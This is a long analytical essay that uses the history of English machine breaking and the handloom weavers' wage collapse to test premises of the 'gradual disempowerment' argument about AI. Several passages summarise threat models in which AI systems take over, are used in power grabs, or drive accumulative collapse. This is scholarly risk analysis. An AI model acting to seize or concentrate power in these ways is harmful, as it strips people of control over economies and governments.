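# What the history of machine breaking says about gradual disempowerment by AI

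## Who the machine breakers were and what they broke

Machine breaking was the deliberate destruction of machinery by workers, to force better terms from an employer or to keep a machine out of a trade. It went on in England from the late seventeenth century to the 1830s. The best-known machine breakers are the Luddites, textile workers of the Midlands and the North who attacked knitting frames, cloth-finishing machines and power looms between 1811 and 1816. They signed their letters in the name of a leader called Ned Ludd. In the Swing riots, a larger outbreak that began in 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines.

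"Luddite" now means a person who dislikes new technology, and historians long described the machine breakers in much the same way. In *The machine breakers* (1952), Eric Hobsbawm complained that even good scholars still treated Luddism as a pointless frenzy. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), set out to rescue the stocking knitter, the cloth cropper and the handloom weaver from "the enormous condescension of posterity". Later research mostly supports them on at least one point, that the breakers usually knew which machine they wanted to break, who owned it and why they wanted to break it. Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, adds that many of the machines had been in use for years before anyone attacked them. The attacks came after a change in trade or in what an employer was doing with the machine.

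### Working at home for a merchant

Few of the textile workers in this history worked in factories. Much of the cloth and hosiery trade ran on the putting-out system, in which merchants supplied materials, and sometimes tools, to people who worked at home for a wage per piece, called the piece rate. If a merchant cut the piece rate, a family had to make more pieces to earn the same money. The merchant didn't have to pay for a factory building or overseers, but he had little control over how fast anyone worked, and he could not guard his property because it was scattered through cottages and village workshops.

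The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) describes how the organization of the trade varied by region. In the West of England, a master clothier bought the wool and passed it along a chain of specialists, who worked in their own homes or on his premises and owned none of it. In Yorkshire, thousands of small masters bought their own wool, made it into cloth at home with their families and a few journeymen (hired craftsmen), and sold the cloth undressed to merchants in public halls at Leeds and elsewhere. The committee thought the essential difference was whether the people doing the work owned the goods.

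Factories were still a small part of the Yorkshire trade. The committee estimated that they produced at most 8,000 pieces of cloth a year, compared with about 466,000 pieces that were recorded in 1805 at the fulling mills, where woven cloth was thickened. It told the small masters that their fear of the factory was, "at present at least", unfounded.

Ownership affected how people received a new machine. In the late eighteenth century the scribbling engine mechanized one of the slow jobs that prepared wool for spinning. Griffin writes that people in Yorkshire accepted it after some early opposition because scribbling was only one of several tasks that journeymen did in a small clothier's workshop. In the West, scribbling was the whole living of specialist men whom the clothiers hired directly, and resistance there was fierce and lasted much longer.

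### Four trades and their machines

Framework knitters, also called stockingers, made stockings and lace, mainly in Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire. The stocking frame they used was itself a complicated machine, worked by hand, and the trade had used it for about two hundred years. It cost too much for most knitters to buy. Adrian Randall explains in *Engines of Mischief* (2006) that they rented frames instead and owed the rent every week whether they had work or not. In an 1814 letter quoted by Hobsbawm, the town clerk of Nottingham wrote that knitters who owned their frames could hurt a firm simply by withdrawing their work, whereas firms that rented frames out could "acquire entire control of their workmen".

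Knitting had once provided a comfortable living. Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* describes how this drew in many newcomers, who wore down earnings in the less skilled branches. By 1811 the knitters objected particularly to the use of wide frames to make stockings. An ordinary frame produced a stocking as a tube, while a wide frame produced a flat sheet of fabric, which a hosier could cut up and have sewn into stockings. These "cut-ups" were cheap and of poor quality, and women or apprentices with little training could make them. Knitters had used wide frames to make pantaloons for years, and nobody had objected.

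Croppers, called shearmen in the West of England, finished woollen cloth. They raised the nap, or loose fibre, with teasels, then spread the cloth on a table and shaved it smooth with a weighted pair of shears. MyLearning's *A Cropping Table* illustrates the process from a museum collection. The shears weighed 40 pounds and were four feet long, according to Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*. The work was skilled and well paid, and croppers did it side by side in shops belonging to merchants or to master dressers, who finished other people's cloth for a fee. The shears generally belonged to the shop, so the men had only their skill and a strong union, which Randall considers one of the most powerful provincial craft unions of the period. Two machines could together do the croppers' work, with the gig mill raising the nap and the shearing frame cutting it.

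Handloom weavers were far more numerous. Parissa DJangi, in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (2025), puts their number in Britain at 250,000 around 1800 and 7,000 sixty years later. Weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire wove cotton, typically at home, on a loom they owned or rented and with yarn that a manufacturer supplied. Plain cotton weaving was much easier to learn than cropping, so the trade could grow very quickly when demand was good. Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom around 1787, but it did not succeed commercially, and a Manchester factory that tried an improved version burned down in suspicious circumstances. Randall writes that only by 1811 could a power loom weave coarse calico at a profit. The power loom took over the central task of the weaver's trade and moved it into factories.

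Farm labourers worked for wages on a farmer's land, outside the putting-out system. In winter many of the men threshed, beating the grain out of the harvested corn with a flail, a wooden club swinging from a long handle. The work took strength and practice more than a long apprenticeship, and a flail cost little. Threshing was precious because it gave men paid work in the months when there was least to do in the fields. A threshing machine took that work away, and farmers often had women and children feed it, because they could pay them less. The earliest threat against a machine that Griffin records dates from 1791 in Wimbledon, then a country parish, where a farmer named Patterson had bought one and offered to thresh his neighbours' crops as well.

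### From Spitalfields to Swing

Hobsbawm distinguished two motives for machine breaking, and most later writers have kept the distinction. Sometimes workers broke a machine because it was valuable and they wanted to make their employer pay them more, much as they might burn his hayrick. Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot", and workers could do it without disliking the machine. In other cases they wanted to get rid of the machine because it did their job. Both motives appear in the main outbreaks, often in the same crowd.

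- 1675, Spitalfields in London. Weavers rioted for four days and burned new looms on which, by their own account, one man could do the work of nearly twenty. Griffin counts this as the first major recorded case.
- 1778 to 1780, Lancashire. Crowds attacked spinning machines, but they spared jennies (hand-powered machines that spun many threads at once) with 24 spindles or fewer. They broke the bigger ones, which only a factory could use. At Birkacre a crowd destroyed Richard Arkwright's mill at the second attempt, having lost three men in the first. In Nottingham at about the same time, knitters broke some 300 stocking frames of an entirely familiar kind. The frames belonged to Samuel Need, who had given evidence to Parliament against their demands.
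- 1802, Wiltshire. Shearmen went on strike against gig mills and shearing frames, sent threatening letters, and set fire to mills and to the clothiers' farm property.
- 1811 to 1816, the Midlands and the North. These were the Luddite years, with most of the breaking between March 1811 and the end of April 1812.
- 1826, Lancashire. In three days of rioting at Accrington, Blackburn and nearby, crowds broke about 1,000 power looms. Many handloom weavers were already short of work.
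- 1830, southern and eastern England. On 24 August some two dozen men broke a threshing machine at Wingmore in Kent, after a group had gone round warning local farmers to stop using theirs. By late November labourers had destroyed machines across much of the South. Two threatening letters sent near Dover carried the signature "Swing", and the name stuck.

Before the Swing riots, labourers in East Anglia had broken threshing machines in 1816 and again in 1822. As well as breaking machines, the Swing crowds asked for higher wages and more generous poor relief, and in some places small farmers joined them in demanding lower tithes, the payments farmers owed to the clergy.

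### Three regions under one name

Hard times were a cause of all the Luddite outbreaks. War with Napoleon had disrupted Britain's export trade, the United States had closed its ports to British ships, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor. Otherwise, the regions had less in common than the name suggests.

In Nottinghamshire the quarrel was over wages and the customs of the trade. Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold slipped into workshops and removed the jack-wires, small parts that a frame needed to run, without breaking anything. Griffin writes that they left the wires in local churches as hostages against the hosiers' good behaviour. They wanted the old piece rates, payment in cash and not in goods, an end to cut-ups, and no more work for people who had not served an apprenticeship. The hosiers refused. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham market place, a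 crowd went to Arnold and smashed fifty or sixty frames.

The breaking resumed that autumn. In November a party attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell, and the defenders shot one of the attackers dead. The rest forced their way in and destroyed all the wide frames but left the ordinary ones alone. Luddites soon began breaking ordinary frames too, if the hosier paid below the agreed rate or, in some cases, if women worked them. The Duke of Newcastle, the crown's representative in the county, told the Home Secretary that the trouble came from a newly invented machine that let manufacturers employ women in place of men. He was partly right about the employment of women, but the machine was not a new invention. A local newspaper, the *Nottingham Review*, more accurately reported that the frames were broken "not for being upon any new construction" but for the worthless goods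 made on them.

Yorkshire is the nearest thing to the popular picture of men against machines. The croppers there faced the shearing frame, which threatened to end their craft outright, and from February 1812 they went after it in the villages around Huddersfield. In the first attack, at Marsh, about a hundred men with blackened faces broke into a dresser's shops. Afterwards their leader called a roll in which each man answered to a number. They could be very exact. At Honley a master dresser, James Brook, had already taken his new shearing frame apart for fear of them. They smashed the pieces and left his hand shears undamaged. (Other owners did lose their hand shears, and finished cloth as well.)

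By early April most of the small dressers who had bought shearing frames had lost them or dismantled them. That left the big mills, which were harder to attack. About three hundred men wrecked the frames at Horbury, near Wakefield, but at Rawfolds the owner, William Cartwright, had fortified his mill and stationed soldiers inside. Gunfire from the mill drove off the attackers, two of whom died of their wounds. Two weeks later gunmen murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market.

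In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked power looms. These crowds were bigger and less like workers from a single trade in a dispute with their employers. Attacks on factories overlapped with food riots and agitation for political reform. On 14 April 1812, a crowd of more than 3,000 forced its way into a steam-weaving factory near Stockport in daylight, destroyed the looms and cut up the cloth on them. Ten days later, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton, with about 170 steam looms inside. Many of those who took part were not weavers. Randall notes that only two of the men who died in the fighting over a weaving mill at Middleton were cotton workers. The others were two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier.

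The name the machine breakers shared, Ned Lud, probably began as a joke. In Randall's account, Lud (spelled with one "d" at first) was a knitter's apprentice who was told to "square his needles", meaning to adjust his frame, and flattened them with a hammer instead. Griffin traces the name to a man who broke frames in Leicester in 1779, after whom people in the county called any frame breaker a Ned Lud. DJangi treats the whole story as apocryphal. By the winter of 1811 anyone could sign the name, so its origin hardly matters. Newspapers spread it around the country. In May 1812 a Gloucestershire clothier received a threat about his shearing frames from "E. Lud", who turned out to be a fifteen-year-old employee.

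### How many people took part

Nobody knows who the machine breakers were, because they went out in disguise, left no surviving membership lists, and lived among neighbours who would not inform on them. Historians can count incidents with more confidence than people. For the Midlands, Matthew Roberts, in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters* (2017), found 151 reported incidents in the two main phases, March to April 1811 and October 1811 to February 1812. Only 27 were outside Nottinghamshire, and only 16 episodes of frame breaking took place in Nottingham itself, so the movement was mainly in the villages. Luddites broke about 1,000 frames in all. A band might have six to sixty members, and at least three attacks involved a hundred people or more.

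The reported numbers range from about forty to three hundred men in Yorkshire and reach the thousands in Lancashire. These figures come largely from newspapers, manufacturers and magistrates, many of them badly frightened, so the larger ones may be exaggerated.

The Swing incidents are easy to undercount. In 1969 Hobsbawm and George Rudé listed 1,475, of which 390 were machine breaking. According to Randall's 2009 retrospect on their book, *Captain Swing*, local historians have since raised the total to 3,283, including 539 cases of machine breaking. Part of the increase comes from searching a longer period and a wider area, but even in Kent, which Hobsbawm and Rudé had studied closely, later researchers found many incidents they had missed. The courts heard close to 2,000 cases. The typical rioter in those records was a young or early middle-aged man with a good reputation. Small farmers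 and village craftsmen often joined the labourers and sometimes led them.

Most of these workers had some leverage over their employers and governments, but most still lost control of their trades. The gradual disempowerment argument holds that people in general could similarly lose their influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human work step by step, without anyone seizing power. How far the history of mechanization supports this argument depends on what gave these workers leverage, how they lost it, what their resistance won and whether workers ever regained power.

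## The gradual disempowerment argument, premise by premise

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence without any person or AI system seizing it. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to institutions. In their sense, an economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want.

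"Gradual Disempowerment" makes six claims. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, but may not continue to. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them and partly because they need human work and thought to function. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI systems would pursue those rewards more efficiently than people do. Losses in one domain spread to the others, since money buys influence over laws and laws help decide who makes money. If this goes on unchecked, people could permanently lose their influence. The paper classes this as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects.

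### Steering an institution and being necessary to it

The argument depends mostly on Kulveit and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of influence. Explicit control is influence that people use on purpose, by voting, striking, petitioning or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is the tendency of an institution to serve people because it cannot work without them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and at work, whatever its ministers think of them and even if nobody demands it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate this kind of influence because they have never lived without it.

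Some of the explicit control people have over institutions depends on those institutions needing them. A strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes and unions to lose their force as firms need fewer workers. Consumers can only choose what to buy if they have money, which for most people means wages.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, put it more bluntly in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that democracy spread more through competition between countries than through moral progress, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. If AI can do the producing and the fighting, that advantage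 disappears. Duvenaud's explanation of how democracy spread could be wrong even if he is right about AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live as well as before or much better. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need to live. Duvenaud expects relative disempowerment to come first, perhaps for a long time. Goods and services get cheap, and people live in luxury apartments while a machine economy they don't run grows around them. The danger comes when something basic runs short, perhaps land or energy. An acre that keeps a few people comfortable could then power a lot of computing, and the people on it can't bargain by withholding their labor because they no longer have work.

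The distinction also applies to the history, where evidence that wages rose after mechanization does not show that workers kept any say over their work or their government.

### Governments that live on oil

No country runs without its people's work, so Kulveit and colleagues turn to the closest case, the rentier state. Such a state gets much of its income from oil or a similar source and relatively little from taxing what its citizens earn. Political scientists developed the idea to explain the oil-rich states of the Persian Gulf. A rentier government can pay its officials and its army without much money from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them.

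*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to AI, using Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. It argues that if AI puts most people out of work, governments will collect most of their revenue from the owners of AI, much as these states collect it from oil, and will lose their incentive to look after everyone else. The paper proposes that legislators pass a tax on AI use early, while governments still have a reason to.

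The comparison is suggestive, but factors other than oil could also explain how these states behave. In 1938, years before Kuwait exported any oil, its ruling family pushed the merchants out of the bureaucracy and put relatives in their place. Other Gulf monarchies later did the same, and on one view this explains their survival better than oil money does. Norway, which was a settled democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Gulf governments have also spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies for their citizens without giving them much say, which looks like relative rather than absolute disempowerment.

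On the other hand, an oil state still needs drillers, clerks and soldiers, even if many of them are foreigners. A state that could replace those people as well would depend on its population far less than Saudi Arabia ever has.

### Takeover, power grabs and collapse

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leaves humans disempowered. In the gradual case, firms, ministries and households instead hand over power a little at a time, usually because AI does the job better or more cheaply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects this to happen even if developers succeed in making AI do what its users want, because users will keep voluntarily giving it more power. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future combines the two, with people gradually losing some of their power and then losing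 control of a misaligned AI, unless a faster takeover comes first.

A deliberate power grab needs plotters, such as a general or the head of a company who uses AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal would have stopped a coup. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no plotters, but it might still leave some people in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes published in reply in 2025, makes this its main objection. It concedes that people will no longer earn wages, but argues that some will still own capital and will receive all income if AI systems earn nothing. If AI systems do earn wages, it argues, governments can tax those wages at more than half and give the money to people. It adds that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and would have every reason to agree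 not to compete in ways that would lose them their power.

On this view, if developers solve the alignment of AI systems, the thing to fear is extreme concentration of power. The notes put the chance that all humans lose power in that case at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration or of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. (They also question whether handing decisions to a well-aligned AI would be a loss at all.)

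Wiblin put a similar objection to Duvenaud, who answered with two historical examples. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections. They could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Kings once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. Duvenaud admitted that he had no conclusive argument that the owners of a machine economy would lose their position too. The examples show that ownership and rank can lose their value, but in both cases power passed to other people.

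Mechanization moved power from workers, such as the croppers and weavers, to mill owners. It is therefore good evidence about the concentration of power, but only indirect evidence about a loss of power by everyone. The difference may not matter much to someone who has no capital and holds no office. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the two as parts of one process, in which people lose economic leverage and then political influence, while the owners of AI turn their economic power into political power.

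Opinions on how likely this is vary widely. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100, by any route, at 70 to 80 percent. *Gradual disempowerment*, an April 2025 guide from 80,000 Hours for people choosing a career, reports disagreement about how serious the problem is and uncertainty about what anyone could do about it.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route to disaster, but one that ends suddenly. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a very powerful AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risks, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society until some trigger brings it down. In her 2040 scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and surveillance and faked media have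 worn away public trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, regional conflicts grow into wars, and governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that requires no blackout, in which institutions may run more efficiently than ever while serving people less and less. The decline of the English hand trades looks more like this scenario than like Kasirzadeh's collapse, because the textile industry as a whole kept growing without them.

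### Weaving as a narrow task

Kulveit and colleagues mention the Industrial Revolution mainly to explain why AI could turn out differently. Earlier machines, they write, automated narrow tasks such as weaving, and the economy still needed people for everything else. Even the power loom needed someone to mind it. If AI can do nearly all the work that people do, those it displaces will have no other work to move into, though people disagree about whether new work would appear.

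This makes the weavers an awkward but useful precedent. A cropper in 1812 could take little comfort from the general demand for labour, because his only skill was about to become useless in the dressing shop where he earned his living. When a machine can do a trade's whole job, its workers face on a small scale what Kulveit and colleagues fear for everyone. Griffin's comparison of the two woollen regions fits this quite well, since people fought the scribbling engine longest in the West of England, where men made their whole living from scribbling.

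*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values before AI replaces anyone outright. This early stage may resemble what the machine breakers faced, since they also competed with people who used machines, such as the women and children who fed threshing machines for lower pay.

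### Seven premises that history can test

Kulveit and colleagues make claims about whole economies and states, and there is no historical case on that scale to compare. Smaller premises are easier to check against a strike, a statute or a riot. The seven premises below are a reconstruction, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss the substance of all of them but do not set them out as a list.

1. Dependence: institutions serve the people whose work they need.
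2. Discretion: the people inside a process hold some power over it.
3. Formal voice: laws and votes do less for people once institutions stop depending on them.
4. Resistance: those who lose by the change cannot stop it.
5. Competition: even those who are reluctant to adopt the technology have to.
6. Force: revolt stops being a check on the powerful.
7. Permanence: people do not get back the influence they lost.

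The argument depends on some of these premises more than others. If votes or fear of revolt could protect people whose work nobody needed, losing dependence and discretion would matter much less. If resistance worked, or if reluctant employers and governments could refuse the change, it might never get that far. If disempowerment were not permanent, the result might be several very bad generations but not an existential catastrophe. Because every premise describes a tendency, a single exception does not refute it. The more important questions are what conditions produced the exception and whether they would hold with AI.

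A historian can test the dependence premise by checking whether a group of workers' pay and treatment decline as employers come to need them less. The premise must first be limited to work that people can withhold, because slave owners depended entirely on the work of slaves and did not serve them. It should also distinguish needing weavers in general from needing a particular weaver, whom an employer may be able to replace within a week. Even then, the effect of machines is hard to isolate because other conditions usually changed at the same time. The Luddite years, for example, were also years of war and poor harvests. The best evidence against the premise would be an institution that kept looking after people when it no longer had any use for them. Poor relief for farm labourers in winter is not a clear example, because farmers wanted the same men back at harvest.

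Discretion is the room a person has to decide how, or whether, to carry out a task. Kulveit and colleagues have in mind officials and soldiers, who can stall or refuse when a government gives them orders. Workers in the putting-out system had plenty of discretion because the merchant could not see how fast they worked. Evidence that employers took control of the pace and method of work after bringing in machines or factories would support the premise. It is much harder to find out whether they bought the machines for that purpose, because a machine that gave an owner more control was often cheaper to run too. Factories also created jobs for overseers and mechanics, who had discretion of their own, whereas if AI systems supervised other AI systems, there might be no people in similar roles.

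The machine breakers are poor evidence about elections, because most of them could not vote. But old statutes regulated their trades and they could petition Parliament, so their experience can show what happened to legal protections that employers wanted removed. Later industrial decline, in countries where most adults could vote, comes closer to the case of AI, though the economy still needed most of those voters. Duvenaud predicts that politicians will promise to keep humans in charge but find no workable way to slow automation, so voters will elect them and see nothing change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar possibility, in which people keep formal authority but lose effective influence. The test of a law or an election is therefore whether it still made anyone with power act differently, not just whether the law stayed on the books or the election took place.

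Whether resistance failed depends on what counts as success. The Yorkshire croppers drove the shearing frame out of most small dressers' shops. A delay of twenty years would have let a cropper finish his working life in the trade but done little for his apprentice. Historians probably miss some successes, because riots leave court records and newspaper reports, while a master who doesn't buy a machine for fear of his workmen leaves almost no record. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for imagining societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and the machine breakers show at least that opposition is likely.

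The competition premise is that firms that keep people in jobs AI could do, and states that keep people involved in their decisions, will fall behind those that don't. Historical evidence for it might include a district that kept a machine out and then lost its trade to another district, or an employer who disliked a machine but bought it anyway. An employer's claim that his rivals forced him to buy it is weak evidence, since it was a convenient thing to tell angry workmen. The number of competitors also matters. Thousands of small clothiers had little hope of agreeing to hold back. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests in its notes that the leaders of a few AI companies and governments could reach such an agreement, but it also describes a less favorable scenario with about twenty leading companies and several rival blocs.

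Kulveit and colleagues count the threat of revolt among the things that have kept governments responsive, and they expect it to fade as states rely less on human soldiers and police. Duvenaud adds that if 30 or 40 percent of people had no job and plenty of time, they could protest far more effectively than people can today, and a government might restrict their freedoms for that reason. In the past, governments had to let people move about freely so that they could get to work. Historical cases can show how often riots won concessions and how far the authorities trusted their own troops, but not what happens when the troops are machines, because all the soldiers and militiamen who faced machine breakers were human.

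*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The historical record can show that people recovered their influence, but it cannot show that they never will. Whether a recovery occurred also depends on whom one counts. If a cropper's grandchildren had votes and unions, working people had regained something even though the cropper had not. Such a recovery is reassuring about AI only if it did not depend on employers needing workers again.

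*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives another reason for hope, which is that a slow change gives people time to understand it and respond. Farm labourers also had time, since the threat over the Wimbledon threshing machine came in 1791, nearly forty years before the Swing riots. But most of them could not vote, whereas people in democracies will at least start with the vote.

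## Bargaining power: how the handloom weavers lost it

The dependence premise holds that institutions serve the people whose work they need. Cotton handloom weavers are a good test because estimates of both their pay and their numbers survive. Between 1806 and 1820 the cotton trade took on tens of thousands more handloom weavers, but their weekly pay fell by more than half, which should not have happened if employers look after the people they need.

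### What a worker can hold out for

Bargaining power is leverage over an employer about pay and conditions. In a simplified version of economists' bargaining models, it depends mainly on three weekly amounts of money. The worker's product, y, is what the work is worth to the employer. The outside option, b, is what the worker would get if the bargain failed, perhaps from another job or parish relief. The employer's alternative, c, is what it would cost him to have a machine or somebody else do the same work.

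An employer won't pay more than y, because he would lose money, or more than c, because he could use the alternative. His limit is therefore the smaller of the two, written min(y, c). The worker won't accept less than b. The gap between those limits is the gain from reaching a deal, and the two sides divide it. If the worker's share of the gain is s, a fraction between 0 and 1, the wage is

w = b + s × (min(y, c) − b)

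This works only if c is greater than b. Otherwise the employer would offer less than the worker could get elsewhere, and the worker would leave.

As an invented example, suppose a weaver's work is worth 30 shillings a week to a merchant, the weaver could get 10 shillings elsewhere, and the two split the gain equally. If the merchant has no other way to get his cloth woven, c doesn't matter and the wage is 10 + 0.5 × (30 − 10), or 20 shillings. Now suppose a machine could do the work for 16 shillings. The wage falls to 13, even if nobody buys the machine, because both sides know the merchant could buy one.

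If the machine is taken away again but newcomers to the trade will do the weaving for 12 shillings, the wage is 11 shillings, lower than with the machine. If other jobs in the district vanish too, the weaver might get only 4 shillings elsewhere, and equally desperate neighbours might do the work for 8. The wage would then be 6 shillings.

The weaver's work is worth 30 shillings in every case, and the merchant needs just as much of it. The cases differ only in how easily he could do without this particular weaver. (In practice, competing merchants would pass some of the saving on to customers as cheaper cloth, which would also lower y.) Weavers could push c back up if they all refused to work below an agreed rate, but organizing a strike was a crime at the time.

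### Boom and collapse

Handloom weavers owed their best years to spinning machines. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), these machines cut the work needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn from more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century to 300 by about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand, so manufacturers competed for weavers.

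William Radcliffe, a Stockport manufacturer, described the rush in an 1828 memoir, excerpted in the Modern History Sourcebook. People turned barns, cart-houses and lumber rooms into loom-shops by knocking windows through the walls. When the old buildings ran out, they built new cottages with loom-shops attached, and these filled at once. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that weavers earned two or three times as much as labourers at the height of the boom. Around 1770, before the boom, the two groups had earned about the same.

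So far the history fits the dependence premise, since employers were short of weavers and paid them well. The women who had spun yarn at home fared much worse. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that many former spinners found work at the loom, and that protests against spinning machines soon died down. But Allen, who looks at wool as well as cotton, thinks the machines caused the first large-scale technological unemployment. He quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who in the 1820s found Cotswold villages where the women and girls had lost their spinning work and had nothing to replace it.

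Acemoglu and Johnson base their account of the weavers' decline on figures that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910. In 1806 a cotton handloom weaver earned 240 old pence (20 shillings) a week, about twice a cotton factory worker's 121 pence. By 1820 the weaver earned 99 pence and the factory worker 124. Acemoglu and Johnson write that weavers were by then earning over 25 percent less than factory workers, but the gap in these figures is 20 percent. The 25 percent may come from the reverse comparison, since factory workers earned a quarter more than weavers. By 1830 a weaver's pay had fallen to 75 pence.

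These are averages. Weavers were paid by the piece, so a fast weaver on good cloth could earn far more than a slow one on poor cloth. The averages probably understate the decline, because weavers worked longer as rates fell. By one account, they worked four days a week during the boom. By the 1830s they were thought to work 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. The extra cloth helped push rates down further.

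A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly pay could buy. The average across these foods was 281 pounds for 1797 to 1804 and 103 pounds for 1818 to 1825. Weavers were petitioning for help at the time and had reason to exaggerate their hardship, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that unsympathetic witnesses gave much the same account. Near Colne in Lancashire, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 25 in 1819 and 12 in 1833. Rent and loom repairs took more than 4 of the 12 shillings in 1833.

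Acemoglu and Johnson think most handloom weavers stayed in the trade because they had few places to go. Cotton factories employed about 126,000 people in 1820, nearly all of them in spinning, and power-loom weaving offered only 11,000 jobs for a trade of 240,000. Many of the factory jobs went to women and children, so a weaver of forty with a family could not really count on earning the average factory wage if he left. Acemoglu and Johnson also cite reports that factory owners agreed not to hire workers who had left another employer in the same area. They accept some of the historian David Landes's explanation, which was that the weavers were obstinate and would not give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline.

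### How many power looms there were

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for most of this. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a 2026 summary of their work by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, says more bluntly that the power loom spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820 and that weavers' wages collapsed "as a result". Acemoglu and Johnson's own figures make that explanation hard to accept for the years before 1820.

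| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Factory weavers in cotton | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | no figure |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 or more |

Some accounts date the 2,400 looms to 1803, which is almost certainly a mistake for 1813, the date Acemoglu and Johnson use. William Horrocks of Stockport, who built the first commercially successful power loom, had only about 50 running in 1800 and did not patent his main improvement until 1803. The mistake matters because 2,400 looms in 1803 would mean the machine was in use before the weavers' pay fell.

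The table also shows that the estimate given earlier, of 250,000 handloom weavers around 1800, is too high. Wood's figure for 1801 is 164,000, and the trade peaked about twenty years later.

The 2,400 power looms of 1813 could not have replaced many people. By Allen's estimates, a good handloom weaver averaged 65 picks a minute (a pick is one pass of the shuttle across the cloth) for 47.5 hours a week. Horrocks's loom of 1803 wove only 35 picks a minute, and improvements had raised this to about 65 by around 1820. A factory could run its looms for at least 12 hours a day. If it did so six days a week, an improved loom wove about one and a half times as much as a good weaver at home. On that basis, the looms of 1813 did the work of at most 3,600 handloom weavers, less than 2 percent of the trade, and those of 1820 did the work of about 21,000, or 9 percent. Over the same seven years, the number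 of handloom weavers rose by 28,000.

### A crowded trade

An older explanation is that there were too many weavers. Thompson held that their position had broken down before the power loom was a serious competitor. Duncan Bythell, whose 1969 history of the weavers Acemoglu and Johnson draw on heavily, described a trade that was easy to learn, needed little money to enter and attracted thousands of people during the boom. He dated the wider use of the power loom to the 1820s. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Cunningham ruled out machinery as the cause of the distress that led 10,000 weavers to strike in 1813, because the power loom "was still in its infancy".

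The timing supports this view. According to Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers*, which also takes its figures from Wood, average pay fell from 21 shillings in 1802 to 14 in 1809. Weavers had therefore lost a third of their pay before power looms could weave even coarse calico at a profit, in about 1811. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton also fell after 1800, although muslin was too fine for early power looms to weave. Cunningham describes silk and linen weaving as overcrowded too, silk partly because the work was not hard to learn and weavers moved into it from declining trades nearby.

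The threat of the machine alone may have kept wages down, as it does in the invented example, where nobody buys the machine. Allen's calculations indicate how strong that threat was. He modelled the profits of a mill with 100 power looms at the average prices of 1800 to 1814. With weavers earning what they actually did in those years, the mill would make a normal return once its looms ran at about 38 picks a minute, close to the speed of Horrocks's loom. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper, and the looms would have had to run at about 64 picks a minute to make the same return.

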